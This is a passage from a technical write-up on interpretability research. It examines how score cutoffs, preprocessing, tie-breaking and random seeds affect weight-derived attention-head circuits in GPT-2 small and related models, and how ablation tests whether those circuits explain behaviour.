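Serrano and colleagues acknowledge that the filter needs weights that vary widely, both across the network and around individual nodes. They suggest checking this first with $k\sum_j p_{ij}^2$, which is 1 when all of a node's edges are equal and averages $2k/(k+1)$ under the null, or nearly 2 for large $k$. It equals one plus the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. Scores with a standard deviation 30% of their mean would give 1.09, well below the null average. Weights between neurons or learned features are more uneven, so the filter may suit them better, although the signs of any signed weights would have to be removed first.

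Unlike a percentile cutoff, this filter depends on the choice of weight. Squaring every score preserves the ranking but makes the shares more unequal, so the filter keeps a different set of edges. Nobody has established whether $C$, $C^2$ or the excess over chance is the right quantity to divide up.

The filter also handles hubs poorly. *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) points out that it does not account for some nodes having stronger connections overall. For example, few of New York's links stand out among its own, but almost all of them are the strongest link of some smaller town, so they survive and the resulting network tends to be highly centralised. Head 4.7 in GPT-2 small may be a similar hub. A filter that admits an edge on the reader's side alone could keep many of this head's links just because it is a hub.

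### A threshold on attention instead of alignment

The cutoff can also be set on a quantity with a plainer meaning, such as an attention weight, but this requires running the model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called ACC++ that starts from one head attending to one token on one prompt. It splits the head's input into what each earlier component wrote along each singular direction of the head's QK matrix, and ranks these contributions by their effect on the attention weight. It then removes contributions, starting with the highest-ranked, until the attention weight falls below a threshold $\tau$. The removed contributions become the edges, and the method repeats these steps for the earlier heads it has reached.

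The threshold $\tau$ has a direct interpretation here, because below it the head no longer attends appreciably to the token. The number of edges is not fixed and varies by task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits average 154 edges on IOI prompts, 81 on greater-than prompts and 28 on a gendered-pronoun task. An earlier version of the method, which approximated attention with a linear function and chose components and directions separately, averaged 639 edges on IOI.

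## How size and connectivity change as the cutoff moves

Raising the cutoff removes edges one at a time, weakest first. It takes three curves to describe what remains: the number of edges, the number of heads that still have an edge, and the share of all heads in the largest connected component. A connected component is a set of heads that some chain of kept edges links together, whichever way the edges point. (Requiring a route in both directions would be pointless, because every edge runs to a later layer and none runs back.)

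The number of edges doesn't determine how many heads a circuit includes or how large its largest connected component is. Sixty edges could form 60 separate pairs, giving 120 heads and a largest component of two. They could all share one head, giving 61 heads in a single component. Or they could link only a dozen heads, one per layer.

The first curve falls by one with each edge removed, so it is smooth unless the scores have a gap. The third changes only when removing an edge splits a component in two, which happens when no other route connects the edge's two heads. Only a few edges can do this. Going down the sorted list from the strongest edge, and marking each edge that joins two heads not yet connected, finds them. The marked edges form a maximum spanning tree. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so the tree has 143 edges, and the components change only when the cutoff passes one of these, not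 any of the other 28,369 candidate edges. But a single marked edge can join a group of 50 heads to a group of 40, so the largest component can lose nearly half its heads while the edge count drops by one.

### When a random graph becomes connected

A graph with edges placed at random gives a benchmark for where this break should come. With $n$ heads and $E$ edges, each head has $c = 2E/n$ edges on average, and a new head reached by following an edge has about $c$ further edges. If $c$ is below 1, following edges outward from a head soon stops reaching new heads, but if $c$ is above 1, it can reach a sizeable share of the graph, called the giant component. The change comes at $c = 1$, or $E = n/2$, which is 72 edges for 144 heads.

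The size of the giant component follows from a similar argument. A head is outside it only if all of the head's links lead to other heads outside it, so in a large random graph the share $S$ of heads inside satisfies

$$S = 1 - e^{-cS}$$

| Links among 144 heads | Links per head ($c$) | Share in the giant component |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 72 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90 | 1.25 | 37% |
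| 144 | 2.00 | 80% |
| 717 | 9.96 | over 99.9% |

A graph with the top 20 edges per channel has 60 edges and is therefore below the threshold, while a top-30 graph has 90 and is above it. With only 144 nodes, though, the transition is gradual. It is spread over something like 58 to 86 edges, and at exactly 72 the largest component would already have around 27 heads. Still, going from 20 to 30 edges per channel to make a fuller diagram may also turn a collection of fragments into a mostly connected graph.

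Real head graphs depart from the benchmark in three ways, and they don't all push in the same direction.

Layer order leaves the threshold near 72 as long as direction is ignored, because every head has 132 possible partners outside its own layer. But the order does change what a component means. Two early heads that write to the same late head belong to one component, although neither can affect the other.

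A pair linked through several channels uses up two or three edges where one would connect it. This raises the number of edges needed.

Hubs lower that number, often by a lot. A link is more likely to lead to a head with many links than to one with few, so if $k$ is a head's number of links, the search continues when

$$\frac{\langle k(k-1)\rangle}{\langle k\rangle} > 1$$

where the brackets are averages over heads. In a random graph the left side is just $c$. Now suppose that 60 links include five hubs with ten links each, and that the remaining 70 link ends go to 70 different heads. The left side is then 3.75 instead of 0.83, so a giant component is possible well below 72 edges.

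### The top 10, 20 and 30 edges

Yamagiwa and colleagues' wiring diagrams of GPT-2 small give three points on the second curve. The table compares their counts with those expected from randomly chosen candidate edges. A random candidate edge touches any given head with probability 1/72, so $E$ such edges should touch about $144\,[1-(71/72)^E]$ heads. The last column counts edges between two of the 36 labelled heads that they used for the IOI test.

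| Edges per channel | Edges in total | Chosen by | Heads touched | Edges between two labelled heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | Projection kernel | 30 | 10 |
| | | Composition score | 30 | 3 |
| | | Chance | 49 | 2 |
| 20 | 60 | Projection kernel | 52 | 18 |
| | | Composition score | 46 | 3 |
| | | Chance | 82 | 4 |
| 30 | 90 | Projection kernel | 58 | 22 |
| | | Composition score | 61 | 10 |
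| | | Chance | 103 | 5 |

Under both scores, the strongest edges touch far fewer heads than the same number of random edges would, so many of them share heads. With the projection kernel, going from 10 to 20 edges per channel adds 22 heads, but going from 20 to 30 adds only six. Most of the edges added in the second step connect heads already in the graph. The average number of edges per touched head rises from 2.0 to 2.3 and then to 3.1, which is why the top-30 diagram looks crowded. Yamagiwa and colleagues chose 20 partly to avoid this crowding, and partly because the extra edges brought in more middle-layer heads with no known role.

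The composition score gains heads more evenly, adding 16 and then 15. It has three links between labelled heads at 20 edges per channel, about as many as expected by chance, and ten at 30. Its poor result in the top-20 diagram is therefore partly due to the cutoff, although the kernel still does much better at every setting.

The number of heads also depends heavily on the score. At the same 60 edges, the circuit includes only 24 heads with linear CKA and 31 with Procrustes similarity, mostly in late layers. So fixing the number of edges can still leave the number of heads uncertain by a factor of two.

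### Head 4.7 as a hub

Yamagiwa and colleagues give every head an outlet score and an inlet score in each channel. A head's outlet score is the sum of its kernels with the later heads for which it has the largest kernel of any earlier writer. Its inlet score is the sum of its kernels with the earlier heads that have their largest kernel with it as reader. Head 4.7 has the highest outlet score in the key channel (264) and the highest inlet score in the value channel (228). It also has the third-highest outlet score in both the query and value channels. If the kernels in its key-channel outlet score are around 10, about twice the chance level, then 4.7 is the best key writer for about 26 of the 84 heads in later layers.

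A head like 4.7 can keep a sparse graph connected. Many earlier heads have edges into its values, and it has edges into the keys of many later heads, so all of them belong to one component even if they have no other edges. Removing it may split that component, so anyone who reports the size of the largest component should also report the size without the biggest hub.

It is less clear whether such a component means anything. Yamagiwa and colleagues identify 4.7 as an identity head, one that attends mostly to its own position and so could pass on what it reads there. The label is only loosely accurate, since on random tokens 4.7 gives its own position an average of only 36% of its attention, compared with 97% for head 0.3. They also point out that the residual stream carries earlier writes to later layers anyway. A relay through 4.7 may therefore add little to what later heads can read directly,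 and two heads connected only through it may have no functional relationship.

Other hubs differ by channel. Head 7.6 has the highest outlet score for queries, 0.1 has the highest for values, and previous-token head 4.11 is second to 4.7 for keys. Negative name mover 10.7 has the highest inlet score for queries, and induction head 5.1 has the highest for keys. Pooling the three channels into one graph joins these separate hub structures.

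### A path is as strong as its weakest edge

A path of several edges survives only while all of them are above the cutoff. If its edges have scores $C_1, \dots, C_L$, the whole path disappears as soon as the cutoff passes

$$\min(C_1, \dots, C_L)$$

A path survives the cutoff only if every edge in it does, so a long path is more likely to break than any single one of its edges. If each edge of a known circuit has an 80% chance of surviving, independently of the others, a path of three edges survives about half the time.

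In the IOI circuit, one route runs from previous-token heads to induction heads, then to S-inhibition heads, and then to name movers. At 20 edges per channel, the projection kernel keeps links for the first step, such as those from 4.11 and 5.6 to induction heads. It also keeps a link for the last step, from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6, but none for the middle step. Yamagiwa and colleagues report that even at 30 edges per channel, no edge runs from the duplicate-token or induction heads to the keys of the S-inhibition heads, because the kernel values for those pairs are small.

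*Interpretability in the Wild* placed this middle step in the value channel, so its absence from the keys is not very surprising. But it is also missing from the value channel at 20 edges, where the only edge between two labelled heads runs from name mover 10.0 to backup name mover 11.3. Recovering the step would require lowering the cutoff further and including every edge that scores higher.

With the composition score, the last step of the broken route breaks too, since head 8.10 has no query edge to any of the name-mover heads in those diagrams. The two ends of the route may still be in the same component, joined by an indirect path through a hub, so a large component is weak evidence that a circuit is complete. A better test would be to check the specific directed paths that a known circuit needs and report the cutoff at which each one breaks.

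### The graph with 1,051 edges

Wang's graph, at the other end of the sweep, keeps the edges that pass a false discovery rate of 5%. Its 1,051 edges link only 717 pairs of heads, because 326 of those pairs are linked through more than one channel. These totals imply that 318 pairs must have two channels and eight must have all three. If the channels were independent, at most about 39 pairs would have more than one. A pair linked through one channel is evidently more likely to be linked through another, so the edge count overstates how well connected the graph is.

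The graph is still well connected, with 133 of its 144 heads in the largest component. That component contains all 717 links, so the other 11 heads have none. A random graph with 717 links would almost never leave even one head without a link. Hubs explain both the large component and the isolated heads. They help a sparse graph connect early, but they also take up links that would otherwise have reached less connected heads.

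This graph has about ten links per head, far above the level at which a giant component appears. Almost any rule that kept this many links would give a connected graph, so its connectedness isn't evidence that 5% was a good error rate. The interesting part of the curve is between the 90 edges of the top-30 diagram and Wang's 1,051, which neither he nor Yamagiwa and colleagues examine.

Wang then divides the component into communities, groups of heads with more links among themselves than one would expect. He weights each link by its number of channels and uses the Louvain algorithm, which looks for a partition with high modularity:

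$$Q = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{L_c}{W} - \left(\frac{K_c}{2W}\right)^2\right]$$

The sum runs over the communities. $W$ is the total weight of all links in the graph, and $L_c$ is the total weight of the links inside community $c$. $K_c$ is the sum of the link weights at each head in the community, so links inside the community count twice. The squared term is the share of the graph's weight expected inside the community if that share depended only on each head's total link weight.

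The result is five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with a modularity of 0.283. That modularity alone is not much evidence that GPT-2 small's heads form distinct groups. An algorithm that searches for communities will find some even in a random graph, and standard approximations for a random graph of this size and density give a modularity of roughly 0.27 or 0.28.

Which heads end up together is better evidence. All five induction heads are in the community of 30, along with previous-token head 4.11 and two of the three IOI name movers, 9.6 and 9.9. If one scattered five heads at random over the 133, they would all land in the same community about once in 440 tries. Some of this probably comes from a single writer, because 4.11 is the top-ranked key writer into every induction head, and heads that share a strong partner tend to be grouped together. (Wang also disabled this community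 to see whether induction depends on it, which is a test of behaviour.)

He calls the communities vertical because each spans at least eight of the twelve layers. The order of the layers partly explains this span, since a community confined to one or two layers would have few or no internal links.

Links also tend to be long. The median link joins heads five layers apart, against four for all eligible pairs.

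| Layers apart | Eligible pairs | Linked pairs | Share linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,584 | 102 | 6.4% |
| 4 | 1,152 | 65 | 5.6% |
| 7 | 720 | 83 | 11.5% |
| 10 | 288 | 40 | 13.9% |
| 11 | 144 | 18 | 12.5% |

Wang interprets this as long-range communication. But his rule compares each edge only with others at the same separation, so the table shows that distant pairs include more outliers for their distance, not that their links are stronger. Distance is also confounded with which heads are writing, because only heads in layers 0 and 1 can write ten layers ahead, and Wang finds that most heads in those layers have many readers. The score may also contribute, since Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the composition score favours widely separated pairs much more than the projection kernel does.

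### The same operation on brain networks

Neuroscientists also turn a matrix of scores into a graph by dropping the weak entries. The nodes are brain regions, and the scores are usually correlations in their activity. Bielczyk, Walocha and colleagues (2018), in *Thresholding functional connectomes by means of mixture modeling*, call recovering the underlying network from such scores an open problem. A fixed cutoff gives denser graphs to people whose correlations are stronger overall, and density affects many graph measures, so two groups can appear to differ in network structure when they differ only in correlation strength. *Functional Network Organization Underlying Individual Differences in False Feedback Susceptibility* therefore keeps the same percentage of links for everyone and repeats the analysis at 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. *Altered functional connectivity of the hippocampus in cortico-subcortical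 networks* cites earlier reports that changing the threshold can reverse the sign of a significant difference between patients and controls.

Keeping a fixed percentage of edges equalises their number but not connectivity, as the wiring diagrams of GPT-2 small also show. The right percentage also depends on the size of the graph, because connecting $n$ nodes takes at least $n-1$ links, or $2/n$ of all possible pairs. The false-feedback study sets a lower limit of 10% to avoid disconnected nodes, which is reasonable for the 200-region network it also analyses. Its main network has nine regions and 36 possible links, so connecting all the regions takes at least eight links, or 22%. For GPT-2 small's heads, the minimum is 143 of the 9,504 pairs, or 1.5%, and for the 1,024 heads of Pythia-2.8B it is 0.2%.

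## Whether the same components stay in the circuit

Two circuits can have the same number of edges and equally large connected components and still consist of different heads. Stability is how far a circuit's membership survives small changes in the cutoff, the score, the weight preprocessing or the random seed. The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap of two sets $A$ and $B$:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

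The overlap is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Suppose one circuit contains heads 4.11, 5.1, 5.5, 6.9 and 7.2, and another has 7.10 in place of 7.2. They share four of the six distinct heads, so the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. If two of the five heads differed, it would be 3/7, or 0.43.

The overlap expected by chance depends on the number of candidates. Two random sets of 60 edges from GPT-2 small's 28,512 candidates would usually share none. Two random sets of 50 heads out of 144 would share about 17, an overlap of about 0.21. An overlap of 0.2 is therefore strong agreement for two such sets of edges but no better than chance for the heads.

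### Changing the cutoff and changing the ranking

If the ranking of edges stays fixed, loosening the cutoff only adds edges, so the looser circuit contains every edge and head in the stricter one. This holds whether the cutoff is a fixed score, a percentile, a quota per reader or a false discovery rate.

Nested circuits still have an overlap below 1, because Jaccard counts a difference in size as disagreement. The top 20 and top 30 edges per channel have an overlap of 60/90, or 0.67, the same as in the five-head example, where one head differed. Dividing the number of shared members by the size of the smaller circuit distinguishes the two cases, giving 1 for the nested pair and 0.8 for the five-head example.

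One edge replaces another only when the ranking changes. Switching from the composition score to the projection kernel changes the ranking, since the two scores disagree among the top 3% of pairs. A different estimate of spread can also change it, because it rescales some strata more than others. When Wang replaced the MAD with the interquartile range, the new and old selections had an overlap of 0.937. If one circuit of those sizes contained the other, the overlap would be 0.939, so almost all of the difference is in size. Using the ordinary mean and standard deviation removed 61% of the edges, so the overlap can't be higher than about 0.39.

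### Margin

An edge's margin is the distance between its score and the cutoff. If a change of method moves every score by at most $\varepsilon$, an edge with a margin above $\varepsilon$ can't cross a fixed cutoff. Under a top-k rule, the cutoff is one of the scores and can also move by up to $\varepsilon$, so an edge needs a margin above $2\varepsilon$ to be certain of staying on the same side.

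The number of edges that a small change in the cutoff adds or removes depends on how many scores lie near it. In GPT-2 small, 78,861 neuron pairs have an absolute cosine of at least 0.23 and 55,991 have at least 0.25, so raising the cutoff from 0.23 to 0.25 removes 29% of the pairs. A much stricter cutoff makes the circuit only a little more stable, because fewer edges lie near the cutoff but the circuit also has fewer edges in total. If the counts fall exponentially between 0.30 and 0.50, raising the cutoff from 0.48 to 0.50 still removes about 22% of the pairs left at 0.48.

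### Weight preprocessing

Two steps in standard weight preprocessing affect edge scores. One folds layer normalisation into the reading weights, as Wang does. The other centres the output weights, which removes the part of each write that layer normalisation would discard anyway.

Yamagiwa and colleagues selected GPT-2 small's top 20 edges per channel twice, once from the original weights and once from the preprocessed weights. The table gives the number of edges that appear in both sets.

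| Channel | Projection kernel: shared edges | Overlap | Composition score: shared edges | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 19 of 20 | 0.90 | 1 of 20 | 0.03 |
| Keys | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 4 of 20 | 0.11 |
| Values | 18 of 20 | 0.82 | 11 of 20 | 0.38 |
| All | 57 of 60 | 0.90 | 16 of 60 | 0.15 |

With the composition score, preprocessing replaces nearly three-quarters of the circuit. The kernel's circuit is far more stable and loses three edges. One of these is the link from S-inhibition head 8.10 to backup name mover 10.6, which is part of the IOI circuit, so even a small change in membership can matter for a particular behaviour.

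Yamagiwa and colleagues do not explain why queries and keys change more than values. Part of the reason may be that the composition score for queries and keys uses the reader's full QK matrix, which includes the layer-normalisation scale twice, through both the query and key weights. The reader's OV matrix, used for values, includes it only once.

After preprocessing, many pairs of heads have composition-score edges in both the query and the key channel. Wang's graph also uses preprocessed weights, so preprocessing may explain some of the pairs he found linked through more than one channel.

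The preprocessed weights seem the better choice for the composition score because they are closer to what passes between the heads. The original output weights include a component that no reader receives, and the original reading weights leave out a scale that the model applies. Yamagiwa and colleagues' IOI comparison used the original weights, so the composition score's poor result there may not carry over to preprocessed ones.

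This choice is easy to make by accident. TransformerLens, a widely used library, preprocessed weights by default in the June 2025 version that Yamagiwa and colleagues used. Version 3, from April 2026, added a way of loading models that keeps the original weights by default, and the old way was removed in September 2026. Computing composition scores with today's default settings will therefore produce a rather different circuit than the 2025 defaults did. If a paper reports only the score and the cutoff, readers don't have enough information to reproduce its edges.

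### Ties

Composition scores are real numbers computed from thousands of weights, so exact ties are very unlikely. Ties are common when heads are ranked by a count, such as the number of kept edges. They also occur with the projection kernel in models with grouped-query attention, because the heads in a group share their key and value scores. A top-k rule may have to keep only some of these tied edges, in which case something other than the score determines which ones stay.

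*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Sheng and Fu trained transformers with 8 layers, 1,024 heads and about 416 million parameters to write proofs in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. Given some hypotheses and a goal, the model must produce the next proof command. Four of the nine tasks need a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from proofs of each. The other five combine rules, as in "(p and q) or r". Names and irrelevant hypotheses vary at random while the rules stay fixed, so differences between circuits are less likely to come from quirks of the text.

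Some of the models were dense, and others were weight-sparse, meaning that training held between 25% and 90% of the weights at zero. Sheng and Fu used learned masks and ablation to extract the circuits, rather than the weights alone. Their overlap sizes therefore apply to weight-derived circuits only by analogy, but the problem with ties would affect any ranked list.

For their main comparison, they took a dense model and a 75% sparse one and selected the ten heads that the most connections in a circuit pass through. They also compared the ten strongest groups of connections, where the connections in a group share the same layer, component types and role in the single-rule and combined tasks. The "near misses" in the table are the failed prompts whose outputs came closest to being right.

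| Comparison of the dense and 75% sparse models | Overlap, solved prompts | Overlap, near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten heads, ties broken by head order | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Top ten heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Top ten connection groups | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Random connection groups, weighted by score | 0.155 | 0.137 |

The first two rows use the same circuits and scores and differ only in how ties are broken. Breaking ties in a fixed order can create agreement. If all 1,024 heads had equal counts in both models, breaking ties by head order would select the same first ten heads in each and give a perfect overlap of 1, even though the counts would not distinguish between heads.

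A significance test did not reveal the problem because it sampled only from heads that the tie-breaking rule had helped to choose. Sheng and Fu drew random sets from the 31 heads that had appeared in any of the top-ten lists for solved prompts. These sets overlapped by only 0.199 on average, so the observed overlap of 0.666 appeared highly significant ($p < 0.001$).

They also ranked heads in ways that don't rely on counts. When they disabled each head in turn and ranked heads by the effect on the loss, the dense and sparse top tens overlapped by 0.00585, which is the value if they share one head on one of the nine tasks and none on the rest. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there is little reason to expect heads with the same number to do the same job in separately trained models, and the low overlap doesn't mean the two models work differently. Anyone who compares weight-derived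 circuits across training seeds will have the same problem unless they match up the heads first.

Connection groups avoid the numbering problem, but their overlap between the dense and 75% sparse models was also close to the random baseline. The overlap was further above the baseline at other sparsity levels. For example, it was 0.326 for the 50% sparse model, against a baseline of 0.186.

Two extractions of a circuit from the same model overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80 in their connection groups. Random selections from the sparse model's candidate groups overlapped almost as much, by 0.75 to 0.77, because there were few groups to choose from. The ranking of the groups was more clearly repeatable. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, the two extractions scored between 0.86 and 0.88, compared with about 0.4 for shuffled rankings.

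### Sweeping a loss budget

Sheng and Fu also varied a cutoff directly. For one type of circuit, they ranked all components once, tested circuits made of different numbers of top-ranked components, and kept the smallest circuit whose loss stayed within a budget $\tau$. Because the ranking didn't change, the circuits at different budgets are nested.

| Loss budget $\tau$ | Circuits that met the budget | Mean share of components kept |
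|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 30% | 36% |
| 0.08 | 63% | 28% |
| 0.12 | 71% | 25% |
| 0.16 | 74% | 24% |
| 0.20 | 76% | 24% |

They then asked whether the budget affects which models have the largest circuits. They compared three groups of models that had the same reinforcement learning but different earlier training. One group had trained only on single-rule tasks, one only on combined tasks, and one on a curriculum that moved from single-rule to combined tasks. At every budget from 0.08 to 0.20, the single-rule group had the largest circuits and the combined-task group had the smallest. At a budget of 0.04, the curriculum group had the largest circuits.

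The order of sizes is therefore stable over most of the sweep. Results at the strictest budget are also the least reliable, because 70% of the circuits there failed to meet it. For those, Sheng and Fu used the tested circuit with the lowest loss. At every budget, two versions of the graph agreed on the order of the three groups. One version has separate nodes for a head's queries and keys, and the other has a single node for both.

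Sheng and Fu point out that a stable order of circuit sizes is little evidence of which components the circuits contain, since two circuits can each contain a quarter of a model's components and have none in common. Similarly, a plot of a weight-derived circuit's edge count against the cutoff is little evidence of which components stay in the circuit.

### Random seeds in community detection

Steps after the cutoff can also add instability. Wang used the Louvain algorithm to divide GPT-2 small's head graph into communities. The algorithm makes random choices, so he ran it with ten seeds on the same 1,051 edges. Nine runs gave five communities each, and one gave six.

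He compared the partitions with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two partitions agree on whether a pair of heads belongs together. It is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for chance agreement. The index between the published partition and the other nine averaged 0.84 and fell as low as 0.67, so a fair number of heads change community from run to run.

The grouping that matters most for his argument is more stable. All five induction heads shared a community with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in all ten runs, and name mover 10.0 was never in it. This is good evidence that the grouping isn't due to the random seed. But the runs all started from the same graph, so they don't show whether the grouping would survive a different cutoff. Unlike circuits, communities are not nested, so adding edges can split a community or move heads between communities. To test whether the grouping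 holds, someone would have to repeat the analysis at several false discovery rates.

### Training checkpoints

Weight-derived scores take little enough compute to calculate throughout training, so researchers can study when a circuit stops changing. Wang's published figures for Pythia-160m give the share of head pairs whose scores are at least two standard deviations above chance.

| Training step | Queries | Keys | Values |
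|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73% | 61% | 15% |
| 4,000 | 66% | 48% | 22% |
| 16,000 | 71% | 58% | 25% |
| 64,000 | 68% | 52% | 25% |
| 143,000 (final) | 65% | 50% | 21% |

The shares of pairs above the threshold change only modestly after step 16,000, but which pairs are above it could change a great deal. In the key channel, 52% of pairs are above the threshold at step 64,000 and 50% at the end. If the final pairs are all among the earlier ones, the overlap is 0.96. If the two sets differ as much as these percentages allow, it is 0.02. Wang reports the totals but not the overlap, which could be computed from the same scores.

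Work by Curt Tigges and colleagues, cited by Sheng and Fu, gives some reason to expect the components to change. In that work, the algorithm behind a behaviour persisted through training while the individual heads that carried it out changed. If this is common, a circuit's list of heads could change even though its description of what the model does stays the same.

Wang found that the public Pythia-2.8B checkpoints labelled step 0 and step 16,000 actually contain the final weights. Comparing either with the finished model would show perfect stability only because the weights are identical, so it helps to check the files before trying this.

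### Several circuits for one task

So far, instability has looked like a fault in the method. But a model may also contain more than one circuit that can do the same task, in which case two methods could disagree without either being wrong. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, went looking for such cases. They used DiscoGP, the mask-learning method, to find a set of edges that performs a task with every other edge set to zero. They then ran it again with a penalty for choosing the same edges:

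$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $E$ is the set of all candidate edges, $R$ is the set of edges already found, and $\sigma(l_e)$ measures how strongly the new mask favours edge $e$.

On the IOI task in GPT-2, this produced two circuits, one with 1,158 edges and the other with 1,289. Both scored the correct name above the incorrect one on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance. The overlap is small, but it is about twice the 46 or so edges that random circuits of these sizes would share. The researchers then found 20 circuits for the task, and the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking as they found more. One circuit had only three edges, and they could forbid any one of the three and still find another good circuit.

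Chen and colleagues conclude that the model normally supports a task through several mechanisms at once. Their results clearly show that more than one circuit can do the task. It is less certain that the model uses all these circuits in ordinary operation, because the search rewarded circuits for differing from one another and had tens of thousands of edges to choose from. Learned masks can also find a working circuit that training did not create, as the high score on the speech encoder with random weights showed.

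The second circuit works perfectly alone, yet removing the first circuit from the full model lowers accuracy to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. This removal leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, along with everything else in the model. Either the 96 shared edges matter a great deal, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. In both cases, the two circuits are not simply independent mechanisms.

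A weight-derived circuit avoids one form of this problem. With the weights, score and preprocessing fixed, there is only one ranking, so repeating the calculation returns the same edges. But getting the same edges isn't evidence that the circuit is the only one, or the one the model relies on. The possibility of other circuits also makes a mismatch with a known circuit harder to interpret. A cutoff that recovers few of the 26 IOI heads may have missed the mechanism, or it may have kept part of another one that does the same task.

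## Whether the thresholded circuit explains behaviour

Agreement with a known circuit is only indirect evidence for a weight-derived circuit, and that evidence is weak if many different circuits can do the same task. A more direct test is to switch off parts of the model, run it on a task and see whether the circuit accounts for what the model does. Researchers call a circuit "faithful" if it passes this test.

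### Sufficiency, necessity and minimality

To ablate a component is to stop it from responding to the input, usually by fixing its output at its average. Let $Q(S)$ be the model's average score on a task when only the components in the set $S$ work normally. Then $Q(\text{all})$ is the score of the intact model, $Q(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything ablated, and $S^c$ is everything outside $S$. Two natural measures are

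$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{Q(S)-Q(\varnothing)}{Q(\text{all})-Q(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{Q(\text{all})-Q(S^c)}{Q(\text{all})-Q(\varnothing)}$$

A circuit's sufficiency is the share of the model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is removed, and its necessity is the share lost when only the circuit is removed. Removing a circuit $S$ leaves only its complement $S^c$, so the necessity of $S$ is one minus the sufficiency of $S^c$. A circuit is minimal if removing any one of its members noticeably lowers its score.

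The whole model is always sufficient and necessary, so sufficiency and necessity scores mean little without the circuit's size. Redundancy also makes necessity and minimality conflict. If heads A and B can each perform the same function alone, removing either one leaves the behaviour intact, so a circuit must include both to be necessary. That circuit isn't minimal, because one head would be enough. GPT-2 small has backup heads of this kind.

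### Possible connections and used ones

Faithfulness can't be measured for a graph thresholded from the weights until a task is chosen, because $Q$ is defined only for a task. Measuring it also requires choosing a subgraph to test. The graph selected at a false discovery rate of 5% links 133 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, so keeping every linked head would exclude only 11.

A single task may have more than one circuit. Franco and colleagues traced the IOI task one prompt at a time and found that the circuits fall into distinct clusters. In GPT-2 small, the cluster depends on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160m it depends on smaller changes in wording. The weights are the same for every prompt, so a weight-derived graph could contain all of these circuits, but we would have to run the model to find out which one a given prompt uses.

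### Removing the induction community

Wang tested his thresholded graph by ablating a community of 30 heads and checking whether GPT-2 small could still copy repeated text. A clustering algorithm had found this community in the 1,051-edge graph, and it contained all five induction heads.

Each of his 32 prompts is a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of the block. No model can predict the first block, but one that can copy will predict the second almost perfectly. The induction gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. For the intact model it is 12.61 − 0.21, or 12.40 nats.

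To ablate a head, Wang froze its attention-weighted value vector at the average over all prompts and positions. The head still writes a constant, so later components receive roughly their usual level of input, but it passes on no information about the text. Setting the output to zero would also remove that constant, which can make a head look more important than it is. He compared each ablation with five random sets of heads with the same number in each layer, and measured the extra loss on ordinary text to check for general damage.

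| Heads removed | Number | Extra loss on ordinary text (nats) | Gain destroyed | Gain destroyed by random sets, median (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole community | 30 | 0.51 | 94.7% | 1.9% (4.9%) |
| Only the induction heads | 5 | 0.09 | 60.8% | 0.5% (1.4%) |
| Everything except the induction heads | 25 | 0.31 | 72.9% | 2.8% (3.5%) |
| Only previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.9% | 0.1% (0.6%) |
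| Everything except 4.11 and the induction heads | 24 | 0.21 | 13.5% | 5.6% (36.1%) |

Turning off the whole community raises the loss on the second block to 11.76 but hardly changes the loss on the first. The model has stopped copying, so the community is necessary for this capability.

Removing head 4.11, the top-scoring key writer into every induction head, reduces the gain by only 1.9%, and removing the other 24 heads reduces it by 13.5%. Removing all 25 together reduces it by 72.9%, far more than the sum, presumably because 4.11 and some of the others can compensate for each other's removal. Wang takes this as evidence that the community contains backup mechanisms that a search for individual induction heads would miss.

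His random sets for the whole community leave the five induction heads working. A better test of whether the other 25 members are special would remove those five heads along with 25 random ones and check whether the gain falls nearly as far. There are also too few random sets. One of those matched to the 24 remaining heads destroyed 36.1% of the gain, compared with 13.5% for the 24 themselves. It may have included an induction head, but five draws are not enough to tell. Even if the real set ranked first out of the six, the p-value would be about 0.17.

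The experiment tests necessity for only one capability at one cutoff, and Wang chose this community because he already knew what it should do. He also removed whole heads, so the edges affected the result only through the clustering, and a graph with many wrong edges could have yielded the same community of 30 heads. Because the residual stream is a sum, a single edge can be tested by subtracting the writer's output from, for example, the input to the reader's queries while leaving every other input unchanged.

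### The same ablation in other models

Wang repeated the ablation on five more models, building a graph and finding a community for each. He used two kinds of random set here, one that matches the community layer by layer and one that matches only its size and avoids the community's own heads.

| Model | Community's share of heads | Five induction heads | Whole community | Random, matched by layer | Random, matched by size |
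|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 12% | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 26% | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 22% | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 17% | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 43% | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

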